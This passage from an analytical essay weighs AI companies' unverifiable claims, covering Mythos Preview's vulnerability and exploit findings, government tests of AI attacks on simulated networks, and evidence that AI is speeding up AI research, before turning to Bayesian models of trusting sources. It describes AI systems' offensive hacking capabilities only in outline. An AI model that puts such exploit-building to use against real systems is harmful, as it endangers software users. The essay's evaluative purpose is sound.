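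A patch is stronger evidence because it comes from someone outside Anthropic who has usually looked at the code and has spent time changing it. The number of patches rose from 97 in May to 629 in November. Maintainers also fix ordinary bugs, so a patch does not prove that the flaw was dangerous. However, more than 90 of the findings now have public entries in CVE, the standard international catalogue of vulnerabilities, which specialists can look up and judge. One is a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, and the ledger lists it as critical.

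Maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. This is weak evidence that the rest were not real, because writing and testing a fix takes time. Anthropic said in May that people's capacity to check, report and patch flaws had become the bottleneck. If so, patches will lag far behind the number of real flaws for a long time.

The ledger improves on the April list by keeping the hash and date of any entry that Anthropic withdraws, marked as withdrawn, so the company cannot quietly drop a finding it has committed to. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. Anyone who wants to prove when an entry existed needs a saved copy of the page. The ledger has 7,349 entries, so most of the candidate vulnerabilities have no published hash.

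Anthropic's claim to have found many real flaws has nevertheless held up. Hundreds have patches, and outside firms judged about 6,000 valid. In the comparison of severity ratings, the firms rated 1,411 flaws high or critical. That is fewer than "thousands", but the comparison covered only some of the flaws they reviewed.

The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reported in May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The partners were searching their own systems as well as public code, and Anthropic withheld the technical details. Until those details come out, readers have little more than the companies' word for the total.

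### One low-severity flaw in curl

A model can find many real flaws without being much better at finding them than rival models. The most widely quoted evidence on this point came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program used in phones, cars and servers worldwide.

Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, which Anthropic had helped to fund, that helps secure open-source software. He never received access, but someone who already had it scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code with the model and sent him the results on 6 May 2026. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, Stenberg and his security team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an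 ordinary bug.

The report also described about twenty bugs without classing them as vulnerabilities. Nearly all were real, and Stenberg thanked Anthropic for them. But other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than those tools had, and concluded that the excitement about it was "primarily marketing".

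Stenberg's verdict on the five claimed flaws deserves a lot of trust, since few people know the code better and he had nothing obvious to gain from rejecting them. He later published the full report, so others can check his reasoning. His conclusion about the model is less certain. The easier flaws had already been fixed with the help of earlier tools, so Mythos Preview had a harder search, and Stenberg could not see how thoroughly the other person had used it. One of his readers suggested scanning an old version of curl from before those fixes, which would have been a much fairer comparison.

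SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that the industry divided over the result. Some thought it showed how clean curl's code was, and pointed to Mozilla, which had used the model to find more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla noted that elite human researchers could have found all of them. On the other side, Erik Cabetas of Include Security said that several organisations with access had told him of results like curl's, but he did not name them, so his evidence was undisclosed too.

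The curl review is also a reason for some caution about the ledger. Stenberg's team accepted one of five findings as a security flaw, while the hired firms accepted 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed. Five findings are too few for a reliable comparison, and the two groups also used somewhat different standards. A firm may count a weakness as real even if the maintainer considers it outside the program's security guarantees, so the firms might have accepted some of the findings that curl rejected.

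### Small models with the haystack removed

A more direct challenge came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, reported that small, cheap models with freely downloadable weights "recovered much of the same analysis" when he gave them the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The LessWrong post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* quotes the main results. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). Another small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

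AISLE had made the task much easier by extracting the relevant code from each program before showing it to the models. In the OpenBSD case, its question also pointed them towards the relevant arithmetic. Mythos Preview had started with the program and a general request to find a vulnerability, although Anthropic's system directed each run to a particular file. AISLE's test therefore shows that a small model can recognise a flaw when directed to the relevant code, but not whether it would have found that code itself.

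The difference matters because of false alarms. A commenter on the same post noted that AISLE's models had correctly reported a flaw in all 18 trials where there was one, but had also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials where there was none. If a program were divided into 10,000 pieces, 10 of which contained a flaw, a model with those rates would flag all 10, along with about 6,660 harmless pieces. People would then have to check about 667 alarms for every real flaw. A better system around the model might filter out most of the false alarms, as AISLE argues, but this test did not show that.

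AISLE has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model", because it sells such a system. That interest is a reason to read its test design closely, just as Anthropic's is. AISLE also has a record that others can check. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* says that AISLE claims to have reported 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and five in curl, and Stenberg lists its tool among those that had helped his project. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) overstated AISLE's result by saying that it had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples, because AISLE had replicated the analysis but not the search.

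Carlini and colleagues had already conceded part of the sceptics' argument in April, when they wrote that Opus 4.6, then on general sale, had found serious vulnerabilities "almost everywhere we looked" but was much weaker at building exploits. The case for treating Mythos Preview as exceptional depends mostly on its ability to build exploits, which neither the curl review nor AISLE's test measured.

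### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack. AISI builds simulated computer networks, gives an AI system an objective inside one, and leaves it to find and complete every step. In the first test, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to profserious in *The 'Mythos Moment'*. AISI estimated that a skilled professional would need about 20 hours to do the same. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI called the model "a step up" over earlier ones, in a field that was already improving quickly.

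AISI does not sell AI models and ran the tests itself, so its result is better evidence than a company's own demonstration. But it warned that the model could take over small, weakly defended networks, and a well-defended company might detect and stop the same attack. The tests also did not check any of the thousands of undisclosed flaws.

In May AISI tested a newer version of the model. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, this version completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per test, the rise from three to six on the first network could be partly luck, but the result on the second is harder to attribute to luck.

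The two versions of Mythos Preview caused much confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used a preliminary version, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was considerably stronger. People who called the model nothing special and people who called it a leap could each cite a real test, because they were talking about different versions.

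Academic researchers have since built harder tests of exploit-writing. The tests use old, patched flaws, so researchers can publish the questions without helping attackers much. One test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, on 21 of the 41. No other model did so even once with the same equipment. In another test, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15.

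Anthropic employees wrote this account, and Anthropic ran its own models in both tests. But the ExploitBench team received the full transcripts and verified the results, which is a stronger check than anything outsiders had in April.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combined about fifteen tests of this kind into one index. Epoch estimated that the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain, but Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits.

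Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. It counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published for 21 notable organisations, and found 142 per cent more in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline and 262 per cent more in May. Either a better model or more spending could explain the increase. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and its partners might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on older models. Epoch thought the clearest gain was that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at picking out serious flaws, which would save people a lot of checking.

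### Whether to withhold the model

Even if Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing exploits, that does not settle whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Anthropic argued that defenders needed a head start. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, so the company was claiming only to give defenders time before such models spread.

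The value of that time depends on how fast maintainers fix flaws. By November they had patched 629 of those Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic notes that users may not have installed the patches. Much of the head start went to checking and reporting flaws, and fixing most of them would have required a longer delay. Supporters of the delay can still say that a general release in April would have left even more flaws open to attack.

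Other critics accept that the danger is real but object to Anthropic deciding who got access to the model. Schneier on Security argued that one company was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that people with no say in the choice would bear the consequences of whatever it missed. Anthropic seems to partly agree, since it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. A person can believe everything the company said about its model and still think a public authority should have decided who got access.

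In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security executive Phil Venables said that companies that had panicked about lacking access to Mythos Preview could run ordinary models on their own code and find plenty of vulnerabilities. This weakens the complaint that Anthropic had left those without access defenceless. It also suggests that attackers could find flaws without Mythos Preview, so withholding it probably slowed the writing of exploits more than the discovery of flaws.

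Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe. That is some evidence about the danger of releasing models at its level, but not much about Mythos Preview, which was considerably better at exploiting vulnerabilities. The absence of a disaster caused by Mythos Preview is no evidence against Anthropic's warning, because most potential attackers could not use the model.

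GPT-2's full release eventually let everyone see what people would do with it. Anthropic has widened access more selectively. In October 2026 it opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals, and the models on offer include a newer one, Claude Mythos 5.1. Their experience should help show how useful such models are for defence, but it will reveal little about what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in April.

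## AI companies' claims from unreleased models and internal measurements, 2023–2026

When Anthropic reports a software flaw, the maintainer can check the code to see whether the flaw is real. Outsiders cannot do the same for claims about an unreleased model or about AI speeding up a company's own research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made large claims of this kind, and employees have made others through leaks.

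### Q* and o1

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within days. On 22 November Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Some people at OpenAI reportedly thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough towards AGI. The only concrete detail reported was that it could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon cited another unnamed person who said the board had never received one.

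Some people guessed that the name Q* referred to Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, and to A*, a standard procedure for finding the shortest route. Others decided that OpenAI had already built AGI and that the board had dismissed Altman because of it.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. The company said o1 solved 83 per cent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o. Reuters had reported in July that a project on this kind of reasoning was formerly called Q*, and people in the field generally treat o1 as the result of that project.

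Between the leak and the release, outsiders could reasonably believe that OpenAI had found a better way to make models reason about mathematics, and that some employees were excited. The one concrete detail in the leak fitted a paper that OpenAI researchers had published in May 2023 on rewarding a model for each correct step of a solution. But nothing in the reports supported the claim that AGI existed, and the story of the letter came from unnamed people who contradicted each other. People who dismissed Q* as gossip underestimated it, since step-by-step reasoning soon became central to the best models. They were still closer to the truth than people who took literally the reported warning of a threat to humanity, since o1 posed no such threat.

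### The letter of June 2024

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with the public. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

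The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, and to set up a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked that employees be allowed to disclose confidential information about risks publicly, without punishment, if those channels failed. OpenAI had only just dropped agreements under which departing employees who criticised it could lose shares they had already earned.

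The letter described no particular danger, so it is weak evidence that one existed. It is more useful for interpreting employees' silence. An employee who says nothing may see no problem, or may see one and be unwilling to lose a large part of their savings by mentioning it.

### Two and a half months of foresight

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared inside information with early knowledge of the future in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026). He estimated that, for helping AI go well, the private information employees of a leading AI company normally get would be as useful to him as a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now.

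He is an outsider who hears rumours and constantly talks to company researchers, so someone who relies on newspapers would probably gain more from the job than he would. He said he was not very sure of the figure. The median answer from company staff he had asked was similar, but he had not done a proper survey, and people who know each other and trade gossip may share the same mistakes.

He thought insiders' most valuable knowledge was about safety work, such as how companies shape a model's character and combine safety training with the training that makes a model more capable. Employees can also judge whether their managers would act well on evidence of a problem. Some insiders he knew had moderately changed their views of the risk because of what they had learned, while others said it made little difference.

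Early knowledge of what new models can do came second. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten months. Competition has since shortened such delays. Even Anthropic, which held back Mythos Preview, published test results a month after it began using the model internally. Insiders are sometimes surprised too, as they were by the public's reaction to ChatGPT.

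Shlegeris put technical secrets last. Models that anyone can download were not far behind the companies' own, which suggested to him that the companies had few large secrets about methods. There had been exceptions. For example, people at OpenAI and Anthropic had known how best to balance a model's size against the amount of its training data before DeepMind published the result.

If he is roughly right, secret evidence cannot explain most of the difference when an insider expects AGI many years earlier than well-informed outsiders do. Knowing about new models a few months early can justify some extra confidence about the next year, but a larger disagreement must come mostly from how people interpret evidence they share, or from what they want to be true.

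But Shlegeris expected the gap to widen if AI began to speed up research. A company that pulled ahead would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its own researchers. Each month of delay would also hide more progress. Regulation or pressure from employees might work against this, but he thought the leading company would probably become less transparent when outsiders most needed to know what it was doing.

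### Claude's share of the work

In 2026, the main question about AI companies' private evidence was whether AI had begun to speed up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, argued that public benchmarks "can't reveal" AI's effect on AI development and that direct evidence from inside companies was needed. This is true, but it also makes the companies the main source of evidence on the question.

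Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". Amodei has access to Anthropic's records but is largely an outsider to OpenAI and Google. The essay provides his testimony about the trend, but no common measurement of it across companies.

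Five days later Anthropic published an index of AI's role in its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

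Anthropic found that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5, so "led" does not mean that Claude chose what to investigate or worked without people.

The rise is also less dramatic than it looks. A task counts towards the 26 per cent only once it reaches level 4, so a modest improvement in Claude could push many tasks to that level within a few months. The index also does not show that these tasks mattered equally to progress. Epoch AI created the scale, having divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, and called its list a best first attempt.

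Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. The models might have the same blind spots as its researchers or overrate their own contribution, and outsiders could not repeat the ratings because the records were private. Publishing the definition still helps, since Anthropic can apply it again next year and other companies can adopt it. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, the company said it wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

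### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on how often a person may step in, so a system could qualify while failing fairly often or needing a good deal of help.

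The company published more detail about how its researchers used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves. In mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

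OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and reported that success rates generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which may have raised or lowered the reported rates. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Outsiders cannot examine the sessions to resolve the disagreement.

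OpenAI's caveats about its measurements may be the most useful part of its account. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than its separate measures suggested, because the tasks that agents cannot do take up more of people's time as agents take over the rest. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents produced.

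### From more code to faster progress

Large gains on some tasks can produce a much smaller gain overall. Suppose AI makes the steps that take up half of a project's time 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its original time, so it goes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did those steps instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

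METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's code in July. Its simplest formula was:

U = M^β

Here U is the factor by which a researcher's output grows, M is the factor by which the amount of code grows, and β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Under METR's other assumptions, U ranged from about 2.3 to 2.9. METR also warned that the new code might not be equivalent to the old, for instance because AI writes longer programs to do the same job. If half the new code were unnecessary, M would be 4 and U would be 2.

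Asking people directly has not worked much better. Users of AI tools surveyed by METR estimated that the tools had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026, compared with 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspected this was because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI was helping them. If so, that is a reason to discount the other groups' estimates.

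Before METR studied Anthropic's internal data, Todd reviewed the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. He thought Mythos Preview might have been a jump, but it was a single model, and its strength might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute.

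Direct tests of research ability gave the sceptics some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and companies have since built stronger models. But the test shows that an agent can do the technical work of a study without producing research that a specialist would accept.

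### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the best outside evidence so far on whether progress had sped up. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

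The main public evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. With much less confidence, it attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

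Before this, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Its published estimates of the overall speed-up were lower than METR's, at a factor of 1.5 or more in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The two results barely conflict, since Anthropic's estimates are within METR's range. Even on METR's central estimates, in which the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, slightly short of a doubling.

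METR had the scores of three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. Thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument fails when the internal models are included. Outsiders were missing the models that showed the acceleration, which is close to what Shlegeris had feared.

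The estimate could be too high because the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to mark, and AI may be improving faster on those than on work that needs judgement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But METR saw no obstacle that would stop further progress within 12 months, so the pace could increase again. It had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the review.

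Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR conceded that the public would have to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that describing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

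The reason given for the deletions makes sense for this kind of information, as Szilard's did when he withheld the figure for carbon's neutron absorption. A list of the methods that save the most research time would help a competitor. But outsiders cannot tell whether all the deleted material was of that kind, or how strongly it supports the published number.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it, since it was evidently willing to see a company's secret evidence and still call the company's case inadequate. It had reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and found that the evidence presented did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had also shown METR unpublished material for that review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says this material included an internal review and some results of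 monitoring for signs of acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had also not expected to find a substantial acceleration in November.

METR is not completely independent of the AI companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves about how to interpret Anthropic's data.

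### Which results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. The table shows what each measurement counts.

| Measurement in 2026 | Who made it | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | Share of research work in which AI does most of a task under supervision | 26% |
| Agent running time, mid-August | OpenAI | Agents' running time for each workday of human labour | 3.1 workdays |
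| Code calculation, July | METR | Gain in a researcher's output if code output rises eightfold | 2.3–2.9 times |
| Slack polls, October | Anthropic staff | How much more productive people think the best internal model makes them | about 12 times |
| Benchmark progress since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data | Speed of improvement compared with the earlier period | 1.9 times |

The staff's figure of 12 and METR's 1.9 do not necessarily conflict. Employees were judging their own work, and METR treated their quick answers as very weak evidence. Even if each person were 12 times as productive, the company might not progress 12 times as fast, because experiments still need time and computing power. Similarly, Claude could lead 26 per cent of the work but account for less of the progress if its tasks are the least important, or more if those tasks used to hold everybody up.

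The failures of AI agents at real work don't contradict METR either. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models, including two of the strongest, on Epoch's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, but models can fall short of that standard and still save researchers a lot of time. Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to independent research, whereas Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI helping people.

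Todd and METR disagree directly, because both asked whether overall progress had accelerated. METR's answer deserves more weight, since it came later and used internal data, but it applies only to Anthropic. Naam's disagreement with OpenAI is harder to resolve. If he is right that agents had stopped improving on real research tasks, the growth in their running time would mainly show that OpenAI was using more of them.

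### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

The month METR's report came out, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Investors may well pay more for a company whose product helps it improve that product twice as fast. OpenAI also needs a lot of capital, so it has a similar reason to announce that it has built an AI research intern on schedule.

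Anthropic had a reason to publish a low estimate as well as a high one, because alarming claims can bring scrutiny to the company that makes them. After the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. A company that reports passing such a threshold has to explain what it will do about it. The report also led thezvi to repeat a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic's evidence.

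The executives' calls for regulation are similarly hard to interpret. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that while OpenAI was describing its progress, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules. He may have been sincere, or he may have wanted rules that suit OpenAI. Either way, strict new federal rules were unlikely in September. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that when Amodei asked for regulation, President Trump rejected the idea and called fears about AI "a hoax".

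Delay is a more tangible drawback, and OpenAI published figures that help to measure it. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that its new and most advanced model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to the Astra-class training and experiments it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop, so the total amount of this kind of work was almost unchanged.

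## How much an outsider should believe

Before METR published its November report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers had to decide how much to believe an estimate they could not check, as Americans had when Symington and Teller cited secret evidence. They could defer to the people with access, disregard the claim until someone independent verified it, or give it partial weight according to who made it and what they stood to gain.

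### The case for each position

The argument for deference is that an outsider who overrules insiders is correcting people who have seen evidence the outsider has not. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes several philosophers who defend this kind of trust. Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Richard Foley thinks it reasonable to be influenced by other people's opinions even without special information that those people are reliable. John Hardwig says that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind but can still produce knowledge.

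Deference is also quick, which matters if a warning is urgent. Anyone who believed Gilpatric in October 1961, or Anthropic in April 2026 when it said its model had found many real software flaws, was right long before public evidence confirmed the claims.

But deference gives no guidance when insiders disagree. Goldman points out that a listener may be entitled to believe each of two speakers but cannot believe both if they contradict each other. In 1958 Eisenhower and Symington disagreed, and both cited American intelligence. Goldman also imagines a man in a parked car with his eyes shut, listening to somebody describe the passing traffic. He may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Outsiders often cannot make that check when the evidence is secret. Symington, for example, did not know that Lanphier had seen only fragments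 of the intelligence.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport takes the opposite view, that people should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say until somebody can verify it independently. Anthropic had already reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found more than 500 exploitable flaws, some of them decades old, so he saw the "thousands" claimed for Mythos Preview as a larger number rather than a new ability. On one well-known cybersecurity test, the new model scored 83.1 per cent and the old one 66.6, which he called solid incremental progress. Yet much of the press had accepted the company's claims and reported a catastrophe.

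Newport's position works best as a policy for dealing with people who have reasons to exaggerate. If audiences ignore unverified claims, bluffing gains nothing, and a company with good evidence has a reason to let somebody check it. Listeners also don't have to judge the speaker's honesty, a judgment that a skilled speaker can manipulate. The drawback is that verification takes time. Later tests showed that Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits, but some of the best evidence arrived weeks or months after software companies had to decide how to respond.

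Intelligence services give partial weight to their own sources. Since the 1940s many have used the Admiralty Code, which rates the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of the information. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) used it in experiments with 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts. Partial weight is hard to set because nobody can measure a speaker's reliability exactly, and speakers who expect a discount may exaggerate to make up for it. But complete deference and complete disregard also rest on an estimate, because they treat the speaker's reliability as certain or as zero, and the truth is nearly always in between.

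### A partly reliable witness

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann devised a standard model of partial trust, which *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares with its rivals. In their model, the listener does not know whether the speaker is reliable. A reliable speaker affirms a claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable speaker affirms the claim with some fixed probability, whether or not it is true.

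The model needs three numbers:

- h is the probability that the listener gave the claim before hearing the speaker.
- r is the probability that the speaker is reliable.
- a is the chance that an unreliable speaker would make the claim anyway.

If the claim is true, the listener will hear it with probability r + (1 − r)a, because a reliable speaker always affirms it and an unreliable one sometimes does. If it is false, only an unreliable speaker will affirm it, so the probability is (1 − r)a. Bayes' theorem then gives the listener's belief after the report:

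belief = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Suppose a company says that its unreleased model is dangerous. The listener thought this 20 per cent likely beforehand (h = 0.2) and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company is reliable (r = 0.5). Because the company profits from attention, the listener thinks that if it is unreliable, there is an 80 per cent chance it would say this whether or not the model is dangerous.

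Suppose 100 companies make such announcements, 20 about dangerous models and 80 about harmless ones. Of the 20 companies with dangerous models, all 10 reliable ones warn of the danger, as do 8 of the 10 unreliable ones. Of the 80 with harmless models, none of the 40 reliable ones gives a warning, but 32 of the 40 unreliable ones do. That makes 50 warnings, of which 18 are true, so a listener who hears a warning should give it a 36 per cent chance of being true.

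If an unreliable company would give the warning only 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because doing so would lose it customers, there are 12 true warnings and 8 false ones, and belief rises to 60 per cent. The table shows the results for other levels of trust, all starting from an initial belief of 20 per cent.

| Chance that the speaker is reliable | An unreliable speaker would say it 80% of the time | An unreliable speaker would say it 20% of the time |
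|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 36% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 84% |

If a listener trusts one speaker at 50 per cent and another at 20 per cent, the two are equally persuasive when the first has a strong motive to mislead and the second a weak one. An outsider who knows little about a speaker's character can therefore still learn a good deal from the speaker's incentives.

The prior probability matters just as much. If the listener had initially given the claim a 1 per cent chance, the more persuasive report in the worked example would raise that only to about 6 per cent. People who trust a speaker equally may still disagree about a warning because they started with different prior probabilities.

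The report should also change the listener's trust in the speaker. Merdes and colleagues imagine a woman who reads an acquaintance's claim that vaccines cause autism. She now has reason to trust him less, but if she had thought him highly reliable, she also has reason to take the claim slightly more seriously. In the first version of the company example, only 10 of the 50 warnings come from reliable companies, so the listener's trust in the company falls from 50 to 20 per cent, while belief in the danger rises from 20 to 36 per cent.

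The same arithmetic shows why statements against interest carry so much weight. Livermore needed nuclear tests, so an unreliable Livermore might well have accused the Soviets of breaking the limit on them. Suppose the chance of that was 80 per cent and the other numbers are as before. When Livermore's scientist testified that the Soviets appeared to be complying, a listener who had thought violations 20 per cent likely should have lowered that to 4 per cent. Had the same testimony come from a source that, if unreliable, would have made the accusation only 20 per cent of the time, the listener should have lowered it only to 10 per cent.

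The model is a simplification, since real experts are seldom perfectly reliable or entirely indifferent to the truth, and it leaves out systematic liars. Erik Olsson's rival model includes liars, but in it the listener's starting opinion can determine whether a report counts for or against a claim, which Merdes and colleagues find problematic. Both models also need a claim definite enough to be false. The claim that a threat is "expanding daily" is so vague that hearing it should hardly change anyone's mind.

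### When a second witness adds nothing

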